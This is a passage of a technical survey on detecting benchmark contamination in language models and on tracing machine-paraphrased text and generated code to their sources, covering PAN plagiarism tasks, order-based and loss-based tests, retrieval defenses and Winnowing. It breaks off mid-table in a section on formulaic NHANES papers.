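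A text can have a low loss without being in the training data, because stock phrases have a low loss wherever they appear. Some methods correct for this by comparing the loss with a second model's loss, or with how far a file-compression program can shrink the text. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, since a text from the training data seldom contains a token to which the model gives a very low probability.

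These corrections help little with large training sets. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reviews tests in which membership inference barely beat chance on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. The researchers who ran the tests attributed this to the size of the corpus, which the models had trained on only about once, and to near-duplicates, which make seen and unseen texts harder to tell apart.

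Some published results look better than they should because the seen and unseen texts also differ in other ways. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the seen texts are older Wikipedia articles than the unseen ones. Braun separated them with about 86% accuracy using a classifier that never queried the model under test, so a high score on WikiMIA doesn't show that a method detects memorization.

### The order of the questions

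*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a signal of contamination with a statistical guarantee. The questions in a benchmark file are usually in an arbitrary order. A model that has memorised the file should assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, which a model that has never seen the file would not be expected to do.

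The test computes the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions m times and repeats the calculation. If k of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, the p-value is:

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model has never seen the file, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled orders, so p is 0.05 or below in only about 5% of cases. With 99 shuffles and k = 0, p is 0.01, and a lower value takes more shuffles. To avoid the extra shuffles, Oren and colleagues cut the file into 50 blocks and shuffle the questions within each block. They then use a t-test to check whether the published order scores higher than the average shuffle across the blocks.

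To check the method, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with 1,000 questions or fewer.

| Copies of the test set in the training data | Test sets | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | below 0.0000000001 |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | too small for the computer to represent |

In a further experiment with one to seven copies, the method began to work reliably at about four copies, so a high p-value is weak evidence that a model was not trained on the test questions.

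Oren and colleagues audited four public models on seven benchmarks and found one suspicious result, a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions. They don't treat it as proof, since 28 tests would have about a 3% chance of producing at least one value that low even if nothing had leaked. They also found hints of mild leakage from MMLU in Llama 2 and Mistral, but they had to drop 14 of its 57 parts because the questions in those parts were probably not in arbitrary order.

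The order matters because a file may, for example, put similar questions next to each other, and any model would then assign the published order a higher probability. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports p-values below 0.001 on four multilingual benchmarks for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. A meaningful order in the files could explain why all three models failed, but the base version of Gemma passed, which suggests that the leak came with the instruction training.

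The order test detects only a copy of the file, so it misses questions that reached the model reworded or one at a time.

### What happened when the questions were reworded

In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models Is (Too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) measured how well contamination detectors work when leaked questions are reworded. They trained five open models on general instructions mixed with half the questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU. The questions appeared in the training data either verbatim or reworded, and either once or five times.

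The team then tested seven membership inference methods on questions from both halves. It set each method to wrongly flag 5% of the unleaked questions, so random guessing would find 5% of the leaked ones. The table shows the percentage of leaked questions each method found for Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the method measures | Verbatim, once | Reworded, once | Verbatim, five times | Reworded, five times |
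|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with and without example questions in front | 9.9 | 6.5 | 39.6 | 5.1 |
| Least probable tokens (Min-K%) | 11.7 | 5.5 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Loss alone | 10.8 | 5.8 | 35.4 | 5.2 |
| Min-K%, one refinement | 8.8 | 5.6 | 33.7 | 4.1 |
| Loss compared with a lower-case copy | 10.3 | 5.5 | 32.1 | 5.4 |
| Min-K%, another refinement | 6.6 | 4.3 | 20.4 | 5.1 |
| Loss compared with a second model's | 6.2 | 5.9 | 14.4 | 7.5 |

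Even with verbatim questions repeated five times, the best method missed about 60% of them. With reworded questions, no method found more than 7.5%.

Training on the reworded questions still raised the five models' accuracy on the leaked half by an average of 10 points after one exposure and 13 after five. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, 6.6 and 8.9 points. Accuracy on the unleaked half also rose by about 7 points on average, so only about 3 to 6 points of the gain came from having seen the particular questions, and the rest came from practice on that type of question. Spiesberger and colleagues found the same kind of spillover with murder mysteries.

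Another common check is to reword the benchmark and see whether the score drops. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.7% on the leaked questions after five verbatim exposures, and 82.1% when Dekoninck and colleagues reworded them. After training on rewordings instead, it scored 64.0% on the originals and 63.5% on a reworded test. A drop can therefore reveal a verbatim leak, but a steady score doesn't rule out a reworded one.

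All these methods look for memorized wording. A model trained on the reworded problem about Janet's ducks is unlikely to assign an unusually high probability to the original wording, but it may still have learned that the answer is 18.

### Asking for the answer without the working

A better method would test whether the model has linked the question to its answer. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Illusion of Reasoning* by making the model answer at once, with no written reasoning. A capable model can solve many benchmark problems it has never seen by working through them, but it will struggle to answer immediately unless it remembers the answer.

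Some models can do arithmetic without writing it down, so Lan and colleagues compare each benchmark with a copy that has new numbers. One original question concerns six books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, which makes 160 pages per book. The copy has five notebooks in a stack 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch. The answer is then 270, so remembering "160" helps only with the original.

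They first tried the method on two models whose developers had said they trained on MATH's training questions. The table gives the percentage of immediate answers that were correct.

| Version of the MATH questions | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.3 | 49.3 |
| Reworded, same numbers | 30.0 | 43.1 |
| Reworded, new numbers | 20.4 | 31.3 |

On GSM1K, a benchmark that appeared after both models' training, new numbers made almost no difference.

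Lan and colleagues convert the p-value of each comparison into a "contamination confidence" C:

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), and C = B / (B + 1)

A p-value of 0.05 gives a C of 0.71, and 0.01 gives 0.89. Any p-value above about 0.37 gives 0.5, meaning no evidence. C is the highest probability of a leak that the p-value could justify for someone who began with even odds, not the probability of a leak itself, despite its name.

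The hardest test used two models trained on six rewordings of every question in half of a benchmark. The confidence was close to 1 on the leaked half and between 0.50 and 0.64 on the held-out half. This is much better evidence than there is for the other new methods, because the models had trained on rewordings and each model had a clean comparison group. Accidental leaks would probably involve fewer repetitions, though, so the method may miss some.

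The procedure for building the comparison copies only works for questions that contain numbers, and the method judges whole benchmarks rather than single questions. It is also less certain on closed models. If the weights are downloadable, the tester can skip the model's reasoning by starting its response at the final answer, but with a commercial service the tester can only ask the model not to reason, and future models may not comply.

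### Familiarity with a benchmark's style

CoDeC, from NVIDIA, measures whether an example from a benchmark helps the model with the next one. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compute the average log-probability that a model gives to a question x, then put another question from the same benchmark in front and compute it again. For a benchmark of N questions, the score is the share for which the extra question lowers the probability:

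Δ(x) = log-probability with the extra question − log-probability without it

score = (number of questions with Δ(x) < 0) / N

An unfamiliar benchmark usually scores low because seeing one grade-school maths problem shows the model what the next will look like. A model that already knows the style gains nothing from the example, and the example may disrupt what it has memorised.

Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models with public training data, ranging from 410 million to 56 billion parameters. They measured AUC, the probability that a dataset from the training data gets a higher score than one the model has never seen. CoDeC's AUC was 99.9%, compared with 75.7% to 89.6% for three loss-based methods. Almost all training datasets had CoDeC scores above 80%, and unseen ones had scores between 0% and 60%.

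They also fine-tuned a small model, Pythia 1.4B, on reworded benchmarks and report clear signs of contamination on the originals. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one small model, and fine-tuning on a single dataset exposes a model to the leaked material much more heavily than an accidental leak would.

CoDeC probably works on reworded questions because it responds to features that rewording doesn't change, such as format, topic and typical structure. This also makes a high score harder to interpret. After training on part of MMLU, a model scored high on MMLU questions it had never seen. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that training on similar data can produce a high score, and that a high score therefore doesn't prove the benchmark was in the corpus. The method was more selective in one real case, where Qwen 2.5 scored 100% on GSM8K's training questions and 27% on its test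 questions. Its developers had included the training questions in its training data and filtered out material that overlapped with the test questions.

The results for large models are also ambiguous. Llama-Nemotron Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, scored below 20% on every benchmark. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models rely less on memory, but CoDeC may instead be less sensitive to leaks in them, and the validation tests included no model larger than 56 billion parameters. GPT-OSS 20B, by contrast, scores above 99% on everything because it keeps predicting the end of the text and the start of a chat.

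### Signals inside the model

An outsider who has a model's weights can look for signs of memorisation before the model produces any output. In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recorded which digit a model favours after each layer, and found that it settles on a digit in an earlier layer when it seems to have memorised the question. On reworded questions, their classifier flagged 56% to 93% of the supposedly contaminated items and 2% to 13% of the clean ones, depending on the model.

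But the team reworded the questions only at test time. It labelled a question as contaminated if the model could complete the original text word for word, so these experiments don't show what happens when a model has trained only on rewordings. When the team trained a model on known questions in their original wording, the classifier flagged at most 45% of them.

Braun's method uses the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer and updates at each one. It trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell suspect questions from comparison questions by these numbers. The probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and length. Braun therefore measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer and subtracts the pattern found when comparing two groups of questions the model was never trained on. The method also reads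 the numbers before the model reaches the answer, so that the probe isn't simply detecting that the model can produce the answer.

The best test used the models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated by training them 7 or 50 times on a random part of PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. The rest of PIQA served as the comparison. Only one of four tests gave a low p-value, 0.0075, and it was for the model with 7 copies, not 50. The pattern that Braun subtracts is an estimate, and allowing for its uncertainty raised that p-value to 0.0745. The order test had overwhelmingly detected the 50 copies, so the probe missed memorization that was present.

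Braun plans to test the probe on models trained on paraphrases. The probe misses 50 verbatim copies, so it seems unlikely to find reworded ones.

### Rewording database questions step by step

*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends the rewording check to benchmarks in which a model turns a plain-language question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The researchers had GPT-5 write ten rewordings of each question, ranked them by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original's, and measured the accuracy of six models at each rank.

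They summarise the trend with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of ranks. If c is the number of pairs in which the more distant rewording does better, and d the number in which it does worse, then for n ranks:

τ = (c − d) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A value of −1 means that accuracy falls at every step, and 0 means that there is no trend.

| Benchmark | Released | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
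| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

On Spider, every model lost more than 10 points on the most distant rewordings. Safarzadeh and colleagues suspect that models have had more exposure to the older benchmarks. They ruled out length as an explanation, and the trend persisted when another model wrote the rewordings.

The evidence is only a correlation across four benchmarks, which may differ in other ways, and the team tested no model whose training data is known. One of the team's examples suggests a different explanation. A Spider question asks for "all distinct countries", and when it was reworded to ask for "unique countries", the model left out the SQL keyword DISTINCT. The original question includes the keyword itself, so the rewording could be harder even for a model that had never seen Spider.

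SPENCE also tests whether a model relies on the original wording, so it has the same weakness as the simple rewording check. A model trained on many rewordings of Spider would probably do well at every rank and appear uncontaminated.

### What a positive result establishes

At most, these methods show that a model has seen a benchmark. The order test supports the most specific conclusion, that the training data contained the questions in their published order. If a model can answer a question immediately, even when it is reworded, but not when its numbers change, this suggests that the model saw the question in some wording. A high CoDeC score may only mean that the model saw similar material.

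None of the methods identifies which document brought the question into the training data. A GSM8K problem could have come from the benchmark's own file, a forum post, a textbook that a model wrote, or another company's dataset, and each could leave the same trace in the model. A test on the model can therefore suggest that it trained on some variant of the question, but can't show which one. Only a search of the corpus shows which documents leaked, as Braun's comparison of detection methods also points out.

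Questions can also leak during the test, when an agent with web access finds the benchmark online. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a classification of leaks, treats this kind as the easiest to check because the evaluator already has the evidence in the transcripts. A transcript may record which page the agent opened, so an outsider can sometimes trace the leak to a particular document without the developer's help.

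## Passages rewritten by language models and the search for their originals

A teacher or editor who suspects plagiarism has the variant and needs to find the original, whereas someone searching training data for leaked test questions starts with the original. The variant may be a reworded paragraph in an essay or a whole research paper rewritten for publication. Sometimes the teacher or editor already has a likely source and only needs to compare two texts, but more often the source could be any of millions of documents.

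### The PAN 2025 task

PAN, a series of competitions in forensic text analysis, held a plagiarism task from 2009 to 2015 and revived it in 2025 for passages reworded by language models. Each system gets a suspicious research paper and a possible source, and must mark every reused passage in the paper and the source passage it came from.

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built from 100,000 papers on the preprint archive arXiv, each paired with the paper most similar to it. In 75% of the pairs, the organisers replaced between a fifth and all of one paper's paragraphs with paragraphs from the other, which Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 or Mistral had reworded. In another 20%, a model reworded some of a paper's own paragraphs, so the text was partly machine-written but not plagiarised. The remaining 5% were unchanged.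 After the organisers discarded faulty items, 78,038 pairs remained.

The rewritten passages came from three prompts. The most common asked for a paraphrase "for a professional audience", which often changed technical passages very little. A tougher prompt asked for as little shared wording as possible, and the third also supplied the preceding paragraph so that the rewrite would fit its surroundings.

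The organisers compared the entrants with four baselines. Three of these split both papers into paragraphs, computed an embedding of each paragraph, and reported the closest pairs above a threshold set on the training data. The fourth came from the 2012 competition. It removes spaces and punctuation and looks for shared runs of 50 characters, according to *Team jr at Generative Plagiarism Detection 2025* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

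The organisers also ran most of the systems on data from the 2012 competition, which their abstract wrongly dates to 2015. The table gives each system's recall and precision, both counted in characters.

| System | Recall, 2025 data | Precision, 2025 data | Recall, 2012 data | Precision, 2012 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq embeddings (baseline) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| yukino (entrant) | 0.50 | 0.48 | not run | not run |
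| chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui (entrant) | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| foshan-university (entrant) | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2 embeddings (baseline) | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 embeddings (baseline) | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| jrluo (entrant) | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Shared runs of characters (2012 baseline) | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

Linq, an embedding model built for search that the organisers added only after the competition, did best on the new data. Its precision was 0.58, so over 40% of the text it flagged was not plagiarised. The Llama 3.3 baseline flagged paragraphs that a model had reworded without plagiarising about twice as often as it flagged plagiarised ones. Because the organisers had paired papers on similar subjects, almost any paragraph in one resembled something in the other.

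On the 2012 data, the entrants found at most 10% of the stolen text. They had set their thresholds on the 2025 papers, and plagiarised passages in the older competitions were sometimes shorter than a sentence. This also hurt the baselines that work by paragraph. Linq reported each stolen passage about eight times, and PAN's overall score, plagdet, penalises such repetition:

plagdet = F1 / log2(1 + average number of reports per passage)

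With eight reports per passage, the divisor is about 3.2, which reduced Linq's F1 of 0.55 to a plagdet of 0.17. The 2012 baseline scored 0.29 on the data it was built for. Neither approach is reliable on a new collection without retuning, which is a problem for a university that has no solved cases to tune on.

### One entrant's method

The team called yukino had the best overall score of the four entrants. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Semantic Similarity and Overlap Ratio Optimized for Generated Plagiarism Detection*, describe their method, which combines meaning with wording:

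1. Split both papers into sentences and remove common words such as "the".
2. Represent each sentence by the average of its words' embeddings, as Kao did with the net neutrality comments.
3. Score each pair of sentences by averaging two numbers, the cosine similarity and the share of the shorter sentence's words that also occur in the other.
4. Link pairs that score at least 0.46, and merge linked sentences into passages if they lie close together.
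5. Keep a passage only if it has at least 190 characters, scores at least 0.47, and shares at least 36% of its words with the source.

The last rule removes many accidental matches but also limits how much rewording the system can handle. The paraphrase of the clinic record shares only 5 of its 18 words (28%) with the original. A longer passage reworded as thoroughly would fail the test, however similar its meaning.

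Mo and colleagues found 73% of the stolen text in the validation data, but only 50% in the hidden test data. They may have fitted their thresholds too closely to the data they had.

Luo and colleagues, who entered as jrluo, removed sentence pairs with little shared wording and passed the rest to a small trained classifier. Their system found 39% of the text reworded with the simple prompt but only 21% of the text reworded with the hardest one. They required more overlap for the harder rewrites than for the simple ones, which seems backwards and probably contributed to the drop.

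### Measuring how much a source helps

Two papers can be highly similar just because they share a subject. In *Beyond Representational Similarity*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead test whether reading the source makes the suspicious text easier for a language model to predict. They use the same log-probabilities as the loss that outsiders measure when they look for leaked questions. Summing these over a text P, rather than averaging them, and reversing the sign gives cost(P), the length of the shortest code that could store the text using the model's predictions.

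The program computes this cost twice, once for P alone and once with the candidate source S placed in front of it. The difference is the gain:

gain = cost(P) − cost(P given S)

Suppose a model gives the words "twelve thousand" in the clinic paraphrase a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the clinic record and 1 in 2 with it. Those words then add ln(500), or about 6.2, to the gain. A word such as "had" adds almost nothing because the model can predict it with or without the record.

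To check that the gain came from reused content, Guo and colleagues took 300 pairs from PAN 2025 and replaced parts of the source evidence with unrelated news text. The more of the real evidence they kept, the larger the gain on the stolen passages, while the gain on newly written passages stayed close to zero. They got the same result with three language models.

They then tested whether the method could tell if one paper borrows from another, which is easier than marking the borrowed passages. Their test set had 6,791 pairs based on PAN 2025, of which 4,777 contained reused text.

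| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Innocent pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Llama 3 8B, no examples) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 99.8% |
| Linq embeddings | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 66% |
| Overlap of character runs | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 39% |
| Encoding gain (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 20% |

The judge labeled nearly every pair plagiarism, so its F1 of 0.83 is what a program that always gave that answer would get. The judge was a small, old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

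The encoding gain was clearly the best method, but it still flagged a fifth of innocent pairs. If an editor compared a suspicious paper with 20 related papers, one of which was its source, the method would probably flag the source and about four innocent papers, so only one in five flagged papers would be the source.

Guo and colleagues also ran the method on 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same event. They report that a version with a classifier, trained on how the gains are spread over the words, flagged only 0.125% of the pairs as reuse. The simple average, which achieved the F1 of 0.94 in the table, flagged 63%. Some of these flags may have been correct, because nobody had checked whether the articles were independent, and newspapers often rewrite the same agency report.

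Guo and colleagues call the gain evidence of dependence, not proof of origin, because a shared topic or terminology can also make a text easier to predict. The gain depends on which text comes first, but a positive value does not show which text is the source, because a paraphrase can also help predict the text it was based on.

### Finding the sources among 100,000 papers

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's competition, in which systems had to find the sources themselves. Language models wrote papers by merging two, three or four genuine ones on related subjects. Entrants received 200 of these papers and searched a collection of 100,000 articles for their sources.

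The model first merged two papers into a new one, then merged the result with the next source, and so on. With four sources, content from the first two went through three rounds of rewriting, while content from the last went through one. The organisers expected the earliest sources to leave the faintest traces and gave them less weight in some of the scores.

Six teams entered. The table shows the average share of a paper's true sources that each system returned in its first 10 and first 100 results. It includes two systems that Guo and colleagues ran on the same task. BM25, which appears in several rows, is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight.

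| System | Sources in first 10 | Sources in first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding gain, applied to 1,000 candidates (Guo and colleagues) | 90% | 96% |
| JLP: BM25 and embeddings, one sentence at a time | 85% | 96% |
| ENGsTF: BM25 and embeddings, then a second model to reorder | 67% | 84% |
| FosuAI: BM25, one paragraph at a time | 63% | only 10 returned |
| BM25 with the whole paper as the query (Guo and colleagues) | 52% | 74% |
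| ENGsTF: embeddings alone | 43% | 68% |

The JLP team used each sentence of the suspicious paper as a separate query and combined the results. It tried passages of up to ten sentences, but single sentences worked best. The content of a single sentence probably comes from one source, while a query made from the whole paper mixes several.

Almost every system easily found at least one source. JLP's method nearly always put a correct result at the top of the list, but finding the other sources was harder. To find them, Guo and colleagues averaged the gain over only the 2% of words that benefited most from a source, so that a source used for just two paragraphs could still rank high. Each comparison requires a language model to read both papers, so they applied the method only to the 1,000 best candidates from ordinary search. Checking 200 suspicious papers this way takes 200,000 comparisons.

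Their lead over JLP may be smaller than it looks, because they chose their settings on some of the 200 papers and then reported results for all of them, whereas JLP tuned its system on 200 test papers it had made itself.

The task was also easier than a real investigation. The organisers used three language models to help select the 200 papers, and the selection favoured those that kept recoverable traces of their sources. Greiner-Petter and colleagues concede that a real plagiarist would not take care to keep the sources traceable.

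The organisers noticed that numbers survive rewriting well. Models tend to preserve them as facts, so a rewritten paper may share unusually many numbers with its source. The organisers built a simple baseline that ranks articles by matching numbers alone. An investigator could do much the same by hand, starting with the most unusual measurement in the paper.

### Searching a provider's own records

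A company that offers a language model online can see everything the model writes. Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (March 2023) that such a company should store every output and let others search the store. The company would compare a suspicious text with every stored output and report a match if the highest similarity score passes a threshold.

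A large-scale test used two databases of 15 million machine-written passages each, one in the style of old books from Project Gutenberg and one in the style of Wikipedia. Another model paraphrased 2,000 of the passages, and the search for their originals used a threshold that would mistakenly match 1% of human-written texts.

| Database | Paraphrases found among 1 million passages | Paraphrases found among 15 million passages |
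|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg style | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Wikipedia style | 90.0% | 80.4% |

An honest text is more likely to resemble something in a larger database, so the threshold has to rise and the detection rate falls. Krishna and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic at about 2 billion visits a month at the time. If the Wikipedia detection rate kept falling by 9.6 points with every fifteenfold increase in database size, it would be around 63% for a database of that size. The paper acknowledges that a false positive rate of 1% is also high for accusations. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 100 students.

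The search also depended on length. It found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when they were only 20 words long, and its results levelled off at around 50 words. BM25 did better than embeddings. In a test with 9,000 stored answers from three models and the most heavily altered paraphrases, BM25 found 95% of one model's texts, while embeddings found 75%. The paraphraser evidently left enough rare words unchanged for BM25 to match.

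Krishna and colleagues estimated that a month of ChatGPT's output would fill five terabytes, about as much as a portable hard disk holds, so storage has not been the obstacle to searching for originals.

### Privacy and the providers who keep no log

A searchable store of outputs would reveal information about the people who requested them. Someone could submit a sentence about a neighbour's illness and learn from a match that a user had probably discussed it with the model. Krishna and colleagues suggested limiting access to trusted users such as teachers, capping the number of searches, removing private details, and answering each search with only yes or no.

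A yes-or-no answer may be enough for a teacher who wants to know whether a student used a chatbot, but tracing a text to its source requires the matching output and preferably the prompt. If the user pasted in someone else's article and asked for a rewrite, the prompt contains the source record. The provider therefore holds the best evidence of where the text came from, but the privacy measures keep that evidence from the person whose work was taken.

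Deletion is another difficulty, because European data protection law lets people ask companies to erase their data, and this would also erase the evidence. Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI-written text could justify refusing such requests for a time, but they cite no ruling that supports this. They noted that in 2023 OpenAI kept conversations for 30 days even after users had opted out of storage. A dispute over a published article could easily begin after those 30 days.

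The larger gap is that each provider can search only its own records, and people who run a model on their own computers leave no central record. The four models that wrote the PAN 2026 papers can be downloaded, so a plagiarist who used them could avoid every provider's log without trying to. In such cases, only the public documents are left to search.

The method can also wrongly flag human-written text as machine-generated. If a chatbot recites the Gettysburg Address, the speech enters the database, and anyone who later checks it will get a match. Krishna and colleagues recommend that providers search their training data as well, since a text found in both places is probably human writing that the model memorised.

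### What repeated paraphrase does

Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each passage only once. They expected that running a paraphrase through the model repeatedly would change its meaning too much for it to be useful. PADBen, the test collection for detectors, includes some measurements of this change in meaning.

Zha and colleagues ran a ten-round rewriting experiment on 100 human-written texts with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Most of the movement away from the originals came early, and the average cosine distance from them had already reached 0.122 by the sixth round.

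| Pair of texts | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Human original and one paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.068 |
| Human original and sixth-round paraphrase by Qwen3-4B | 0.122 |
| Human original and tenth-round paraphrase by Qwen3-4B | 0.134 |
| Paraphrased human texts and a separate group of machine-written texts | about 0.70 |

If the last row is roughly the distance between unrelated texts, ten rounds of paraphrase moved a text only about a fifth of that distance. A search with a fixed similarity threshold of 0.9 would miss the tenth version, whose similarity is 0.866. A search that returns the nearest texts could still find the original, depending on how many other documents are closer. There may be hundreds for a news story or a standard definition, and there may be none for an unusual argument.

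These are averages for a small number of texts, one model and one embedding. The embedding might miss changes that a reader would notice, so ten rounds may have altered a date or dropped a "not" without moving the text's embedding very far.

*SEFD* (2024) also keeps a pool of machine-written texts, but handles repeated paraphrasing by replacing the older version in the pool with each new paraphrase it recognises. The next paraphrase then only needs to resemble the latest version. This is similar to linking records through intermediate versions, and it relies on the system seeing those versions. If someone paraphrases a text ten times in private and submits only the last version, the system has no intermediate versions to match it against.

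Replacing the older version of a text with its paraphrase suits a program that only has to decide whether a text is machine-written. For tracing, it would be better to keep every version and link each one to the version before it. Otherwise the source is gone from the pool and the chain ends at the latest paraphrase.

### Searching the web for the source

*SearchLLM* (Nguyen-Son, Dao and Zettsu, 2026) is designed to recognise texts that a language model has paraphrased. It uses a search engine to find candidate sources on the open web, so it doesn't need a provider's log. It then has a model generate new versions of the candidates and measures how similar these are to the suspicious text. It uses new versions because a machine paraphrase should resemble another machine paraphrase of the same source more than it resembles the source itself.

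Nguyen-Son and colleagues run this procedure before existing detectors and report that it consistently improves their accuracy on paraphrases that stay close to the original. Those accuracy figures measure how well the program recognizes that a model did the rewording, but not how often the search finds the true source, which limits every later step. The search won't return a source that is behind a paywall, in a printed book or in another student's essay.

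*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) compares human-written news articles with language models' rewrites of them. The rewrites stayed close to their sources but were less similar to other journalists' articles on the same topic than those articles were to each other. This should help an embedding search distinguish the true source from other reports of the same event.

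When models and journalists rewrote the same news agency text, the models left out more than twice as many of its named entities, such as people, places and organisations. Names are often the best search terms, so the source of a model's rewrite may be hard to find with keywords, even if the two are easy to match once the source is found.

### Winnowing

Programmers have the same problem with code. A model that completes a program may reproduce part of its training data, including code whose licence requires the user to credit the author. The classic tool for finding copied code is MOSS, which universities use to check programming assignments. It uses an algorithm called Winnowing to turn each file into a set of fingerprints.

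The program first strips out comments, spaces and other details that do not affect how the code works. It then hashes every run of k characters and slides a window over the list of hashes, keeping the smallest hash in each window. Here is an invented list of seven hashes with a window of four:

61, 23, 88, 40, 35, 72, 19

| Window | Smallest hash |
|---|---|
| 61, 23, 88, 40 | 23 |
| 23, 88, 40, 35 | 23 |
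| 88, 40, 35, 72 | 35 |
| 40, 35, 72, 19 | 19 |

The file's fingerprints are 23, 35 and 19, so the program stores three numbers instead of seven. If another file contains the same four hashes in a row, the program will keep the same smallest hash from that window. Each hash covers five characters, so four consecutive hashes cover eight, and any two files that share a stretch of eight characters are certain to share at least one fingerprint.

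MinHash keeps only the smallest hash in the whole document for each hash function, so a short piece of code copied into a long file would hardly change its signature. Winnowing takes fingerprints from every part of the file, so a small copied piece still produces matches.

MOSS stores the fingerprints in an index that lists the files containing each one. It ignores very common fingerprints, looks up the rarest ones first, and ranks the files it finds by the Jaccard similarity of their fingerprint sets. Search time grows in proportion to the size of the collection, which becomes a problem with billions of files.

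### Tracing generated code to its source

In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model to give a code fragment an embedding close to that of the file it came from. A vector database returns the 100 files with the nearest embeddings, and Winnowing reranks them. Lookup time grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, and the researchers estimate that it would stay within milliseconds even for 100 billion files.

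The experiments used 10 million files from The Stack v2, a public collection of source code, with some held back for testing. The test queries were fragments cut from these files. In about half the tests, a program first replaced some of the frequently used names in the fragment with random strings, to imitate a model that adapts code to the user's project.

The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, as a percentage, for searches of a collection of 100,000 files. A query scores 1 if the true source ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and these scores are then averaged. OLMoTrace, which finds sequences that exactly match training data, was tested only on the fragments with changed names.

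| Fragment length (tokens) | Embeddings alone | Winnowing alone | Both | OLMoTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.5 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| 15 | 21.9 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| 30 | 53.8 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 39.2 |
| 60 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 89.6 | 44.3 |
| 120 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 95.4 | 53.4 |
| 480 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 67.3 |

For fragments of at least 60 tokens, or about six lines of code, the combination beats either method alone. For very short fragments it does worse than Winnowing, because the embedding search often fails to put the true source among the 100 candidates. OLMoTrace struggles because every changed name breaks the exact run of tokens it searches for. Winnowing also loses the fingerprints around a changed name but keeps those in the rest of the code.

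Raising the chance of replacing a frequent name from 10% to 60% lowered the combined method's average score over all lengths only moderately, from 72.6 to 68.6.

These tests do not measure performance on code that a model has actually rewritten. No language model wrote any of the queries, and nobody added, removed or reordered statements in them. Gurioli and colleagues deliberately excluded such variants because a fragment changed that much might derive from one file or generalise over many, so there may be no single correct answer. The accuracy figures also come from 100,000 files, and only the speed estimate extends to billions. A larger collection contains more near-identical files that the search could mistake for the original, as was the case with Krishna and colleagues' stored texts.

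When the method finds the right file, a user can easily learn whom to credit and on what terms. Every file in The Stack v2 has a permanent identifier from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, which leads to the repository, its history and its detected licences. Tracing code this way depends on the developer publishing the training data. If the data is secret, a search of public code may find a similar file but can't show that the model was trained on it.

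## Copycat research papers built on public health data

Two research papers can address the same question with the same data without sharing a sentence. Medical journals have published many such papers since 2022, often using the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). For this survey, the US government interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years and runs laboratory tests on them. Anyone can download the results, which now cover more than 700 variables, and free software packages fetch them automatically. A researcher can pick one variable and one disease, run a standard analysis and write up any link that appears.

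### Counting the papers

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched two indexes of research papers, PubMed and Scopus, for titles that contained "NHANES", a word such as "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". They kept the 341 papers that linked a single predictor to a health condition.

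| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
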